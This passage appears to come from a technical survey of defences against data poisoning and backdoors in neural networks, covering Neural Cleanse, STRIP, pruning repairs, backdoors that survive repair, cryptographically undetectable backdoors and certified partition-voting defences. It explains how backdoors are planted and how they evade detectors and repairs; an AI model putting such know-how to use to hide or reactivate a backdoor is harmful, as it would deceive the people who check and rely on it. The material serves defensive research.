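On graphs, CoGBD flags a fixed 3% of nodes, which is in effect a guess at the poisoning rate. In the SPEAR test on OGB-arxiv, it flags about 4,060 nodes although the attacker altered only 565, so at least about 3,500 of the flagged nodes are clean. The subgraph attacks on Cora involve 40 victims and 120 trigger nodes, but CoGBD flags only about 69 nodes. It still succeeds there, so a defence can work without finding all the poison. CoGBD limits the harm from false alarms by weighting each flagged node according to its score.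 Without these weights, clean accuracy under GTA on OGB-arxiv dropped from 65.1% to 60.5%.

Yang and colleagues found that flagging a fixed share of nodes worked badly for PRAETORIAN. Flagging the top 1% on Pubmed caught over 97% of the victims, but four out of five flagged nodes were clean, and the attacks still succeeded 65.8% of the time. PRAETORIAN instead sets the cutoff at a gap between the scores of ordinary and suspicious nodes, which reduced the success rate to 1.0%. If it finds no clear gap, it leaves the data unchanged. It also ignores any group of fewer than five suspicious nodes with the same label. These two rules prevent false alarms on clean graphs, but an attacker could exploit them by smoothing out the gap or using very few victims.

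Finding and removing poisoned examples also takes computing time. The spectral signatures method needs two full training runs, and BaDLoss needs 30 passes over the data before the real training starts. PRAETORIAN took 26 minutes to score the nodes of OGB-arxiv and 16 seconds to retrain the model. For a large image or language model, even one additional training run may not be feasible.

Defence settings are hard to choose without knowing the attack. Pan and colleagues varied how strongly CoGBD trains the model away from suspicious labels. Increasing the strength lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, and they chose a value that balanced the two. A real defender can see only the clean accuracy, and so would be tempted to turn this part of the defence off.

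## How well can a backdoor be detected and removed from a trained model?

A user who has only the finished model, and so cannot filter its training data, can search the model for a backdoor, try to remove one without finding it first, or screen inputs while the model is in use. Four well-known methods have different requirements.

| Method | What it does | Clean examples | Access to the model | Extra computation |
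|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger for each class | A labelled set | Weights | One search per class, before use |
| STRIP | Screens each input | A small held-out set | Output probabilities | 10 to 100 extra predictions per input |
| Fine-pruning | Removes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | A labelled set, for both steps | Weights | Minutes to an hour, before use |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Removes neurons that react strongly to small changes | 500 labelled images on CIFAR-10 | Weights | Repeated passes over the clean set, before use |

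### Neural Cleanse

A backdoor gives every input a short route to the target class, because adding the trigger is enough whatever the picture shows. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this into a test. For each class $y_t$, the defender looks for the smallest change that sends all clean images to that class. The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The search minimises

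$$\sum_x \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta)\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1,$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ its classification error and $\|m\|_1$ the sum of the mask values. The procedure adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the change works on more than 99% of the images.

This gives one mask size $s_i$ per class. The defender then calculates an anomaly index,

$$\frac{|s_i-\tilde s|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}_j\,|s_j-\tilde s|},$$

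where $\tilde s$ is the median size. The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the ten classes of a model have mask sizes of 12, 72, 78, 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 106 and 112 pixels. The median is 90 and the median distance from it is 11, so the denominator is 16.3. The first class has an index of 78/16.3, or 4.8, and the test flags it. If the attacker uses a larger trigger and the smallest mask has 60 pixels, the index is 1.8 and the test misses it. The test also fails if the first five classes are all infected and have masks of 12 pixels, because this lowers the median to 52 and the index of each infected class to 0.7.

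*Neural Cleanse* reports that its detection test worked well on models with a single small trigger. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. On traffic signs, the test stopped working when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) interprets an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the model has a backdoor. This is a mistake, because 95% is the chance that a single value from a bell curve lies closer to the centre than that. If the sizes for ten clean classes followed a bell curve, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one fell that far below the median. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the test flagged the attacker's target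 and 23 other people.

Checking that model took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per person. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models in the study, a full check could take 17 days.

The search assumes that one fixed pattern works on every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that a trigger can instead be a change of style, which no mask and pattern can represent. The basic search also misses triggers that work only on images of some classes. The defender can search every pair of source and target classes separately, but this multiplies the work by the number of classes. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searched this way and still missed WaNet's warping, because clean pairs of classes needed changes as small as infected pairs did.

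A clean class can also have a natural trigger, like the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' example. Lukas and Kerschbaum found a near-perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, the pattern recovered for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane. They also note that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

If the search succeeds, the defender can use the recovered trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of that sample while keeping the correct labels, and trained the model on the whole sample for one pass. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7% on all six models, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The same training without the trigger left the attack success rate at 93% or higher for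 the four patch backdoors.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, screen inputs without examining the model's weights. When an input arrives, the defender blends it with $N$ clean images and runs the model on each blend. A clean frog blended with a truck should confuse the model. If the frog carries a trigger, the blend usually still carries it, and the model keeps giving the attacker's label with high confidence. The defender measures this with the average entropy,

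$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i}y_i^{(n)}\log_2 y_i^{(n)},$$

where $y_i^{(n)}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$-th blend. A blend with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three classes has an entropy of 1.30, while one with 99.9% and 0.1% has 0.01. The defender sets the cut-off from clean inputs alone. On CIFAR-10, a cut-off of 0.28 rejected 1% of the clean images and every triggered one.

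The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends receive the same label. If a model gave "frog" a probability of 99.9% for one blend and "truck" 99.9% for the next, the entropy would still be 0.01 and the input would look triggered. Overconfident models could cause false alarms, or force the defender to lower the cut-off and let more triggers through. The handwritten digits may be an example, since their average entropy was only about 0.2. With the cut-off set to reject 1% of clean digits, STRIP missed 1.85% of those with a square trigger, although the paper claims it always missed less than 1% at this setting.

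STRIP can detect large triggers of the kind that defeat Neural Cleanse. It caught every image with a semi-transparent cartoon spread over the whole picture. When each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own trigger, STRIP detected all ten and missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any class.

STRIP is weaker against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that made a model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as horses 98.2% of the time, but ships and trucks only 19.7% and 12.4% of the time. Blending a triggered image with another can make it look less like one of the seven classes, which probably weakens the trigger. The prediction entropies of clean and triggered images still differed on average, but a defender without examples of the trigger would not know what entropy to use as the cut-off. Triggers tailored to each image, such as those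 of ISSBA, could cause a similar problem if they do not survive the blending.

STRIP more than doubles the time per prediction. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the usual 4.6. Running the blends in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

### Fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced a defence of the same name. It exploits the fact that many neurons in a backdoored network are active only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons from least to most active. The pruning stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

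Neither pruning nor fine-tuning is reliable alone. Fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that are inactive on clean data, because they contribute nothing to the error on those data. Pruning fails if the attacker controls training and concentrates the backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also activate. Liu and colleagues built such a pruning-aware attack on a face-recognition network, and pruning stopped it only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning can change the neurons this attack uses, because clean inputs activate them. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two other networks.

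| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to remove because the attacker wants any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 points.

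On the face-recognition network, Liu and colleagues reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% by fine-tuning alone. Wang and colleagues used the same set of faces and the same type of network, but their backdoor still worked 95.1% of the time after fine-tuning on clean images. The trigger was a pair of sunglasses in the first study and a small white square in the second. Liu and colleagues also trained until the network stopped improving, while Wang and colleagues made a single pass. Either difference may explain the different results.

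In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) changed each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks failed under smaller changes than clean networks did, and most of their errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger.

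For example, suppose a backdoor neuron receives 2.0 from its weights on a clean image and has a bias of $-2.1$. The sum is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. If the weights grow by 20% and the bias shrinks by 20% in magnitude, the sum becomes $2.4-1.68=0.72$, and the neuron starts to push the prediction towards the target class. An ordinary neuron with the same input from its weights and a bias of 1.0 would go from 3.0 to at most 3.6.

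The defender gives every neuron $k$ a value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|,|\xi_k|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

$L$ is the error on the clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the harmful changes to them, and $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second penalises neurons where small changes do damage. The method then removes neurons whose $m_k$ ends up below a threshold. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 $m_k$ values to set, compared with 11 million weights, so a small clean set is enough.

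Wu and Wang compared the repairs on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images. Blend overlays a faint second image, IAB gives each image its own trigger, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern. The two fine-tuning rows use different learning rates. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks, in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Repair | BadNets | Blend | IAB | SIG | Accuracy lost |
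|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 94.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning, slower | 11.7 | 47.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, faster | 3.0 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 5.3 | 65.4 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Fine-pruning did poorly against Blend and IAB, which suggests that their backdoors rely less on neurons that are inactive on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning makes no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons the network can do without. An attacker who controls training could try to violate that assumption, as the pruning-aware attack did with the one behind simple pruning.

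### How researchers test defences

Results like these usually come from the people who designed the defence. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers tested defences in 183 papers. Nearly all the papers appeared at nine leading conferences on security and AI between 2018 and 2025. The papers on STRIP and fine-pruning did not, but the review includes them because later papers often use these two defences for comparison.

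More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, remain the most common attacks. About 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run, and many do not report how it affects a model without a backdoor. In the review's data, about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, although its introduction claims that defences are almost never tested against one.

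Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with about 15 defences (the abstract says 16), five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing time. Most of the defences that worked on handwritten digits failed on ImageNet, where they either left the backdoor in place or greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Only Metasift, which selects data before training, did well on ImageNet, keeping attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, even without an attack.

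Some of these failures may be due to Abad and colleagues using each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of the defences. A real defender, however, could not tune a defence against an unknown trigger. The results also depend partly on chance. When the team repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy barely changed for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

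With neural attention distillation, attacks on CIFAR-100 succeeded 32% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data were poisoned, but only 20.5% of the time at 5%. The 5% average excludes Narcissus, which was one of the five attacks and especially hard to stop. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that can poison at most one class, or 1% of CIFAR-100. The lower average at 5% therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Lukas and Kerschbaum's view that backdoors from fewer poisoned examples are easier to remove. Narcissus also evaded Neural Cleanse and two similar detectors, which generally found BadNets.

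### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most of the defences in the review were developed on convolutional networks, usually ResNets. In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues tested whether Neural Cleanse also works on transformers. They planted patch backdoors in six networks, and the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on every network. The table shows the anomaly index, which must exceed 2 for Neural Cleanse to flag a class.

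| Network | Design | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | Convolution | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| ViT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.71 |
| DeiT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.31 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |

Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in every network with some convolution, but in neither of the pure transformers. In the traffic-sign tests, the smallest masks for ViT and DeiT belonged to classes that had not been attacked. Raj and colleagues suggest searching for triggers made of whole patches instead of single pixels.

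Successful detection did not guarantee a good repair. When Raj and colleagues retrained the traffic-sign models with the recovered trigger, the Compact Transformer ended at 74% accuracy, compared with 95% with the attacker's original trigger. For ResNet-18, the two triggers gave nearly the same result. They describe the study as work in progress, and several indices are so close to 2 that repeating the experiment could change the detection result.

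Abad and colleagues also found that, on handwritten digits, many defences preserved the clean accuracy of convolutional networks but severely reduced that of a ViT. Pruning may also need adapting for transformers. Liu and colleagues tested it only on networks whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive, and most transformers use smoother activation functions. Defences that work on transformers can also fail on convolutional networks, as Subramanya and colleagues' blacking-out defence did on ResNet50.

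### Backdoors that survive repair

A repair can stop a trigger from working without removing what the model has learned about it. Suppose a trigger adds 6 to the score for "aeroplane" on a picture where "frog" leads by 4, so the model answers "aeroplane". If a repair cuts the trigger's contribution to 3.5, the model answers "frog" again. If the same happens on every test image, the attack success rate is zero. Yet more than half of the response to the trigger remains, and a slightly stronger trigger would bring the wrong answer back.

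*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measures how much of a backdoor remains in a model after a defence has been applied. It identifies the neurons involved in the backdoor and compares their responses in the repaired model with those in the original, layer by layer. The responses remained highly similar after a range of defences, even though the attack success rate was low. As the title indicates, an attacker could also reactivate such backdoors.

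Min and colleagues also found, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), that repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor when further fine-tuning included a very small number of poisoned examples. This is a risk for anyone who repairs a downloaded model and then keeps training it on outside data. Their own repair, path-aware minimization, moves the weights further from those of the backdoored model. In their tests, it made relearning much harder while keeping clean accuracy high. These results show that the problem is at least partly fixable, but not that the repair would withstand an attack designed against it.

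The results above for unlearning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and skip-connection suppression are all attack success rates for the original trigger. They do not show whether the backdoor is gone or only inactive. A more informative test would also include altered triggers and a short period of further training.

### Undetectable backdoors and removal without detection

Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al.) proves this with two constructions, each relying on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

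One construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a component to the network that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. A user who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the honest network. Seeing one triggered input does not help, because its signature is not valid for other inputs. Neural Cleanse fails here because no single pattern triggers the backdoor on all images. However, someone who could read the weights might notice the added component.

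The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone with full access to the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer keeps its random initial values while training adjusts only the layer above. The trainer draws those initial values from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but contains a secret direction, which serves as the key. Telling this distribution apart from ordinary noise would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

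Both constructions require an attacker who controls training. Someone who only contributes data cannot add a component to the network or choose its random numbers, so the theorem does not show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. It also does not apply to users who train a model themselves with their own random numbers. It does mean that passing every available test does not prove a bought or downloaded model is clean.

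Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose, for example, that inputs are strings of bits, and the true label is "odd" if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and "even" otherwise. To classify a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks a random string $r$ and flips the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a 1. The defender then runs the model on the flipped string and on $r$, but never on $x$, and labels $x$ "even" if the two outputs match and "odd" if they differ.

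Taken on its own, each question is a completely random string, so the attacker's trigger has no influence on it. If the model is wrong on 1% of all strings, the defender gets the right label at least 98% of the time. The defender can also repeat the procedure with new random strings and take the majority answer. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or to know whether a backdoor exists.

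Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove related results for true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function dominated by a few frequencies. The guarantee depends on this structure in the task, which the attacker cannot change. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for photographs. STRIP also runs the model on mixtures of images, but it cannot recover the original image's correct label from the outputs, so it can only reject the input.

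## How does training many models on separate parts of the data limit the attacker?

A defender can limit the damage from poisoned data without finding the poison, by letting each example influence only a small part of the system. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this with partition voting, training a separate model on each of $k$ parts of the training set and letting the models vote on every input, with a fixed rule for ties.

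A hash function assigns each example to a part. It turns the example into a whole number, and the remainder after division by $k$ gives the part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, so with 1,000 parts an image with a pixel sum of 312,457 goes into part 457. The assignment must depend only on the example. If the defender assigned images to parts in turn, in order of arrival, an attacker could insert one image at the start of the list and move every later image to a different part.

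### One poisoned example, one vote

If the attacker adds one example, the hash sends it to a single part, and the other 999 parts stay the same. Their models also stay the same, provided that training on the same data always produces the same model. Ordinary training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so Levine and Feizi sort each part and fix the random seed. The added example can then change at most one vote.

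Deleting an example also affects only one part. Altering an example can affect two parts, because the new version may have a different hash. An alteration therefore counts as a deletion plus an insertion.

The most damaging change moves a vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, and ties favour the leader, the prediction survives any

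$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed votes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for "frog", 380 for "truck" and 20 for other classes. The prediction tolerates 110 changed votes, since the count is then 490 to 490 and "frog" wins the tie. If ties favoured "truck", the limit would be 109. In terms of data, the prediction is safe against 110 insertions or deletions, or 55 altered images.

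The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like or how the models work. It also holds if the defender's training set already contains poison. If the vote margin is large enough to withstand 110 changes and the attacker made no more than that, training on the clean data would have led to the same prediction.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. If the winning answer on a triggered input leads by enough votes, training on clean data would have given the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the trigger is a natural feature, like the tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' example.

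### The price in accuracy

Even a unanimous vote of $k$ models tolerates at most $k/2$ changes, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, but more parts leave fewer examples for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. "Tolerated" is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Parts | Images per part | Any poison: one model | Vote | Tolerated | Label flips only: one model | Vote | Tolerated |
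|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | – | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |

The results for label flips are much better because the defender can trust the images. A self-supervised method, which needs no labels, learns features from all 50,000 images, and only a linear classifier on these features has to be trained on each part. With 1,000 parts, each classifier is trained on about five images per class and is still 75.8% accurate. The 392 flips amount to 0.8% of the labels. However, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also alter images, who could poison the shared features and influence all 1,000 votes.

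The best guarantee against arbitrary poison covers nine insertions or deletions, or four altered images, with a clean accuracy of 70.2%, compared with over 90% for an ordinary network. The smallest CIFAR-10 attack mentioned so far altered 25 images, which is more than the guarantee covers, though partition voting might still stop it.

The defence needs a moderate amount of computing in these tests. Training 1,000 classifiers to defend against label flips takes about five and a half hours on one graphics card, plus the time to learn the features. The defender can train the classifiers in parallel. Each prediction then needs a vote from all 1,000. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models.

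### Too few labels and edges on graphs

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that partition voting works much less well on graphs. The version of Cora-ML used in the study has 2,810 papers in seven fields, with 843 labels for training. To defend against label flips, the defender splits the labels among the models and gives every model the whole graph. With 80 parts, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes, but trains on only about five of them because the rest are used to choose the best stage of training. The vote of 80 GCNs is only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

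If the attacker can change edges, the defender splits the edges instead. The Cora-ML graph has 7,981 edges, so with 800 parts each model gets about ten. Even with 50 parts, each model gets about 160 edges, which connect at most 320 of the 2,810 nodes and leave the rest without neighbours.

A GCN without edges is equivalent to an MLP, which is 74.0% accurate on Cora-ML and immune to any change in the edges. An edge certificate is therefore useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds the MLP's accuracy. With more than about 30 parts, the vote's accuracy on Cora-ML falls below the MLP's even without an attack. On Citeseer, the defender would lose no accuracy by ignoring the edges, since the MLP (70.4%) is more accurate than a single GCN (67.5%).

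### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

To make up for the missing data, Gosch and colleagues let each part generate its own. Their method, self-training graph partition aggregation (ST-GPA), first spreads the part's few labels along the edges. Each node has a score for each class, and the table of scores $S$ changes by

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\tilde A S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $\tilde A$ describes the graph's edges, scaled by the number of neighbours, $Y$ holds the known labels, and $\alpha=0.9$ sets how much each node takes from its neighbours. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive pseudo-labels. A GCN then trains on the enlarged set and adds its own 50 most confident predictions per class, and the final GCN trains on everything. Spreading the labels first works better because it requires no training, whereas a GCN that starts from a handful of labels makes poor guesses.

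When the edges are split into parts, a graph convolutional network (GCN) trained on one part's few edges predicts every node's class. The method then connects the pairs of nodes that this GCN most confidently places in the same class, adding up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has, and trains a second GCN on the graph with the added edges.

The voting theorem still applies because each part's pseudo-labels and synthetic edges come only from that part's data and from data the attacker cannot change. A flipped label may lead to hundreds of wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one part, and the theorem already assumes that part's vote is lost.

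With pseudo-labels, the vote's clean accuracy returned to around 80%, and certified accuracy fell much more slowly as the number of flipped labels grew. On two-class Cora-ML, ST-GPA had a certified accuracy of 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped and 36.2% with 10% flipped. The exact certificates by Sabanayagam and colleagues, which apply to single, infinitely wide networks, gave 68.7% and 32.6%. The 66.5% varied by almost 18 points between runs, so the two methods are roughly level, but ST-GPA also works for networks of ordinary width and for much larger graphs.

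The edge certificates are less impressive. With synthetic edges, clean accuracy rose to around 76%, only a few points above the 73% to 74% that the MLP, which ignores edges, scores on the two graphs in the main tests. It is also unclear how much the real edges contribute, because each of the 800 models has only about ten of them. A GCN trained on synthetic edges alone would be immune to edge changes and a more informative baseline than a plain MLP.

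Guarantees against combined changes to labels and edges worked on PubMed, which has almost 20,000 nodes. On the smaller graphs, the defender could use only about ten parts, too few for a useful guarantee against even one change. ST-GPA also assumes that connected nodes usually belong to the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges do.

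### The lethal dose conjecture

Images and graphs differ here mainly in how well a model can learn from a small part of the data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that the amount of data needed for learning limits every defence. Suppose the best possible learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$, up to a constant factor. If $N$ is 50,000 and $n$ is 500, the limit is around 100. The intuition is that with 100 poisoned examples in the training set, a sample of 500, which is just large enough to learn from, will contain one of them on average.

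Partition voting comes close to this limit. With $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each, most models vote correctly, and the majority stays correct as long as the number of changes to the training data is below a fixed fraction of $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, no other scheme can do better by more than a constant factor, and a much stronger defence would need a model that learns from fewer examples.

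Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds for some simple tasks. In one, the inputs already form $c$ perfect clusters, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. It needs about $c$ examples to be likely to see a given cluster. The attacker can defeat any defence by swapping the labels of two clusters, which changes about $2N/c$ examples.

The more general argument compares two versions of a task that require different answers but whose data differ in only a fraction $\delta$ of cases. A learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ examples to tell the versions apart, and an attacker who changes about $\delta N$ examples can make one look like the other. But the learner may need far more than $1/\delta$ examples, in which case the conjecture seems too strong.

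Suppose an image belongs to one of two classes and each annotator is right only 51% of the time. A majority vote of about 1,140 labels is correct 75% of the time, so the conjecture would put the limit for 50,000 labels at around 44. But about 25,500 of the 50,000 labels would be correct and 24,500 wrong, so the attacker would have to flip about 500 to overturn the majority. The gap between the two figures widens without bound as the annotators get closer to guessing and the number of labels grows. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks with clean labels, such as the clusters.

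Its practical advice has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues varied the training images in partition voting with automatically chosen edits such as rotations and colour shifts. The models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on German traffic signs. The defender could therefore split the data into more parts. At similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes to the training data roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs. Wang and colleagues also trained for at least three times as many passes with smaller batches, so the image edits may not explain the whole gain.

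The design of the base model therefore matters, even though the theorem holds for any base model. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi classified handwritten 1s and 7s using 13,007 parts, each with a single labelled image. The models first grouped all the images into two clusters without using labels, so one label was enough to show which cluster was which digit. The vote was 95.5% accurate and kept that accuracy with up to 5,952 flipped labels, almost 46% of the total.

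### What knowledge of the models adds

The voting theorem assumes that one flipped label can always change a model's vote. This is reasonable for a model trained on 50 examples, but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* drops this assumption. Its method, EnsembleCert, takes the number of flips needed to move each model's vote to each class and calculates the fewest flips that could change the overall result.

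Suppose five models vote 4 to 1. The attacker must switch two votes to change the result, so the basic theorem guarantees safety against only one flip. If the leader's four models need 3, 5, 8 and 10 flips to switch, the smallest successful attack takes $3+5=8$ flips, and the prediction is safe against seven. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote to a third class, which reduces the leader's margin by one instead of two but may take fewer flips. EnsembleCert finds the combination that takes the fewest flips, in time that grows only with the square of the number of models.

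The number of flips per model is calculated for infinitely wide networks, whose predictions can reduce to a weighted vote of the training labels, as in the certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues. With two classes, the best possible attack is then to flip the most influential labels first, so the count is exact and quick to compute. This requires a setting that limits how closely the network fits its training labels, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

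On CIFAR-10 with 10 parts, EnsembleCert guaranteed predictions against a median of 219 label flips, while the basic theorem could guarantee at most five. With 1,000 parts, the median fell to 173 because each model had so few examples that a single flip could often change its vote. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The networks in both tests used strong regularisation, which limits the influence of any one label. With weak regularisation, more parts improved the guarantee.

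The newer figure of 219 flips is lower than Levine and Feizi's 392, even though it is a median over correctly classified images only, which makes a high figure easier to reach. The claimed 26.5% improvement compares 10 parts with 1,000 for the same type of network, and that type may suit heavy partitioning less well than Levine and Feizi's linear classifiers.

Surprisingly, a single model trained on all the data often had higher certified accuracy than a vote of many models of the same type. On CIFAR-10, a single infinitely wide network still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, twice as many as the basic theorem can guarantee against with 1,000 parts. The example of the noisy annotators shows how this can happen, since pooling all the labels makes each one matter less. But the result applies only when the attacker flips labels and the features were learned from trusted images. Nobody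 has an equally tight certificate for networks of ordinary width, so partition voting remains more widely applicable.

### Limits on time and on the size of the trigger

A certificate that holds only up to a certain number of poisoned examples offers little protection if the attacker can post as many as they like. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead measure an attack by how long it lasts. They train one model per month on the data from the last $n$ months and let the most recent models vote. An attack that lasts $\tau$ months can change at most $\tau+n-1$ votes, however many examples it adds. If each model uses two months of data, a three-month attack reaches four models. The defender needs reliable dates. An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace pictures that a dataset listed years ago, so the listing date would be misleading.

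Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, limit the size of the trigger. Their method is a form of randomised smoothing, which means averaging predictions over many noisy copies of the data. They train each model on the whole training set with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every image, and the models vote. If the leading class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and the runner-up at most $p_B$, a trigger of size $\|\delta\|_2$ on $r$ training images cannot change the prediction as long as

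$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\sigma\,(z_A-z_B)}{2\sqrt r},$$

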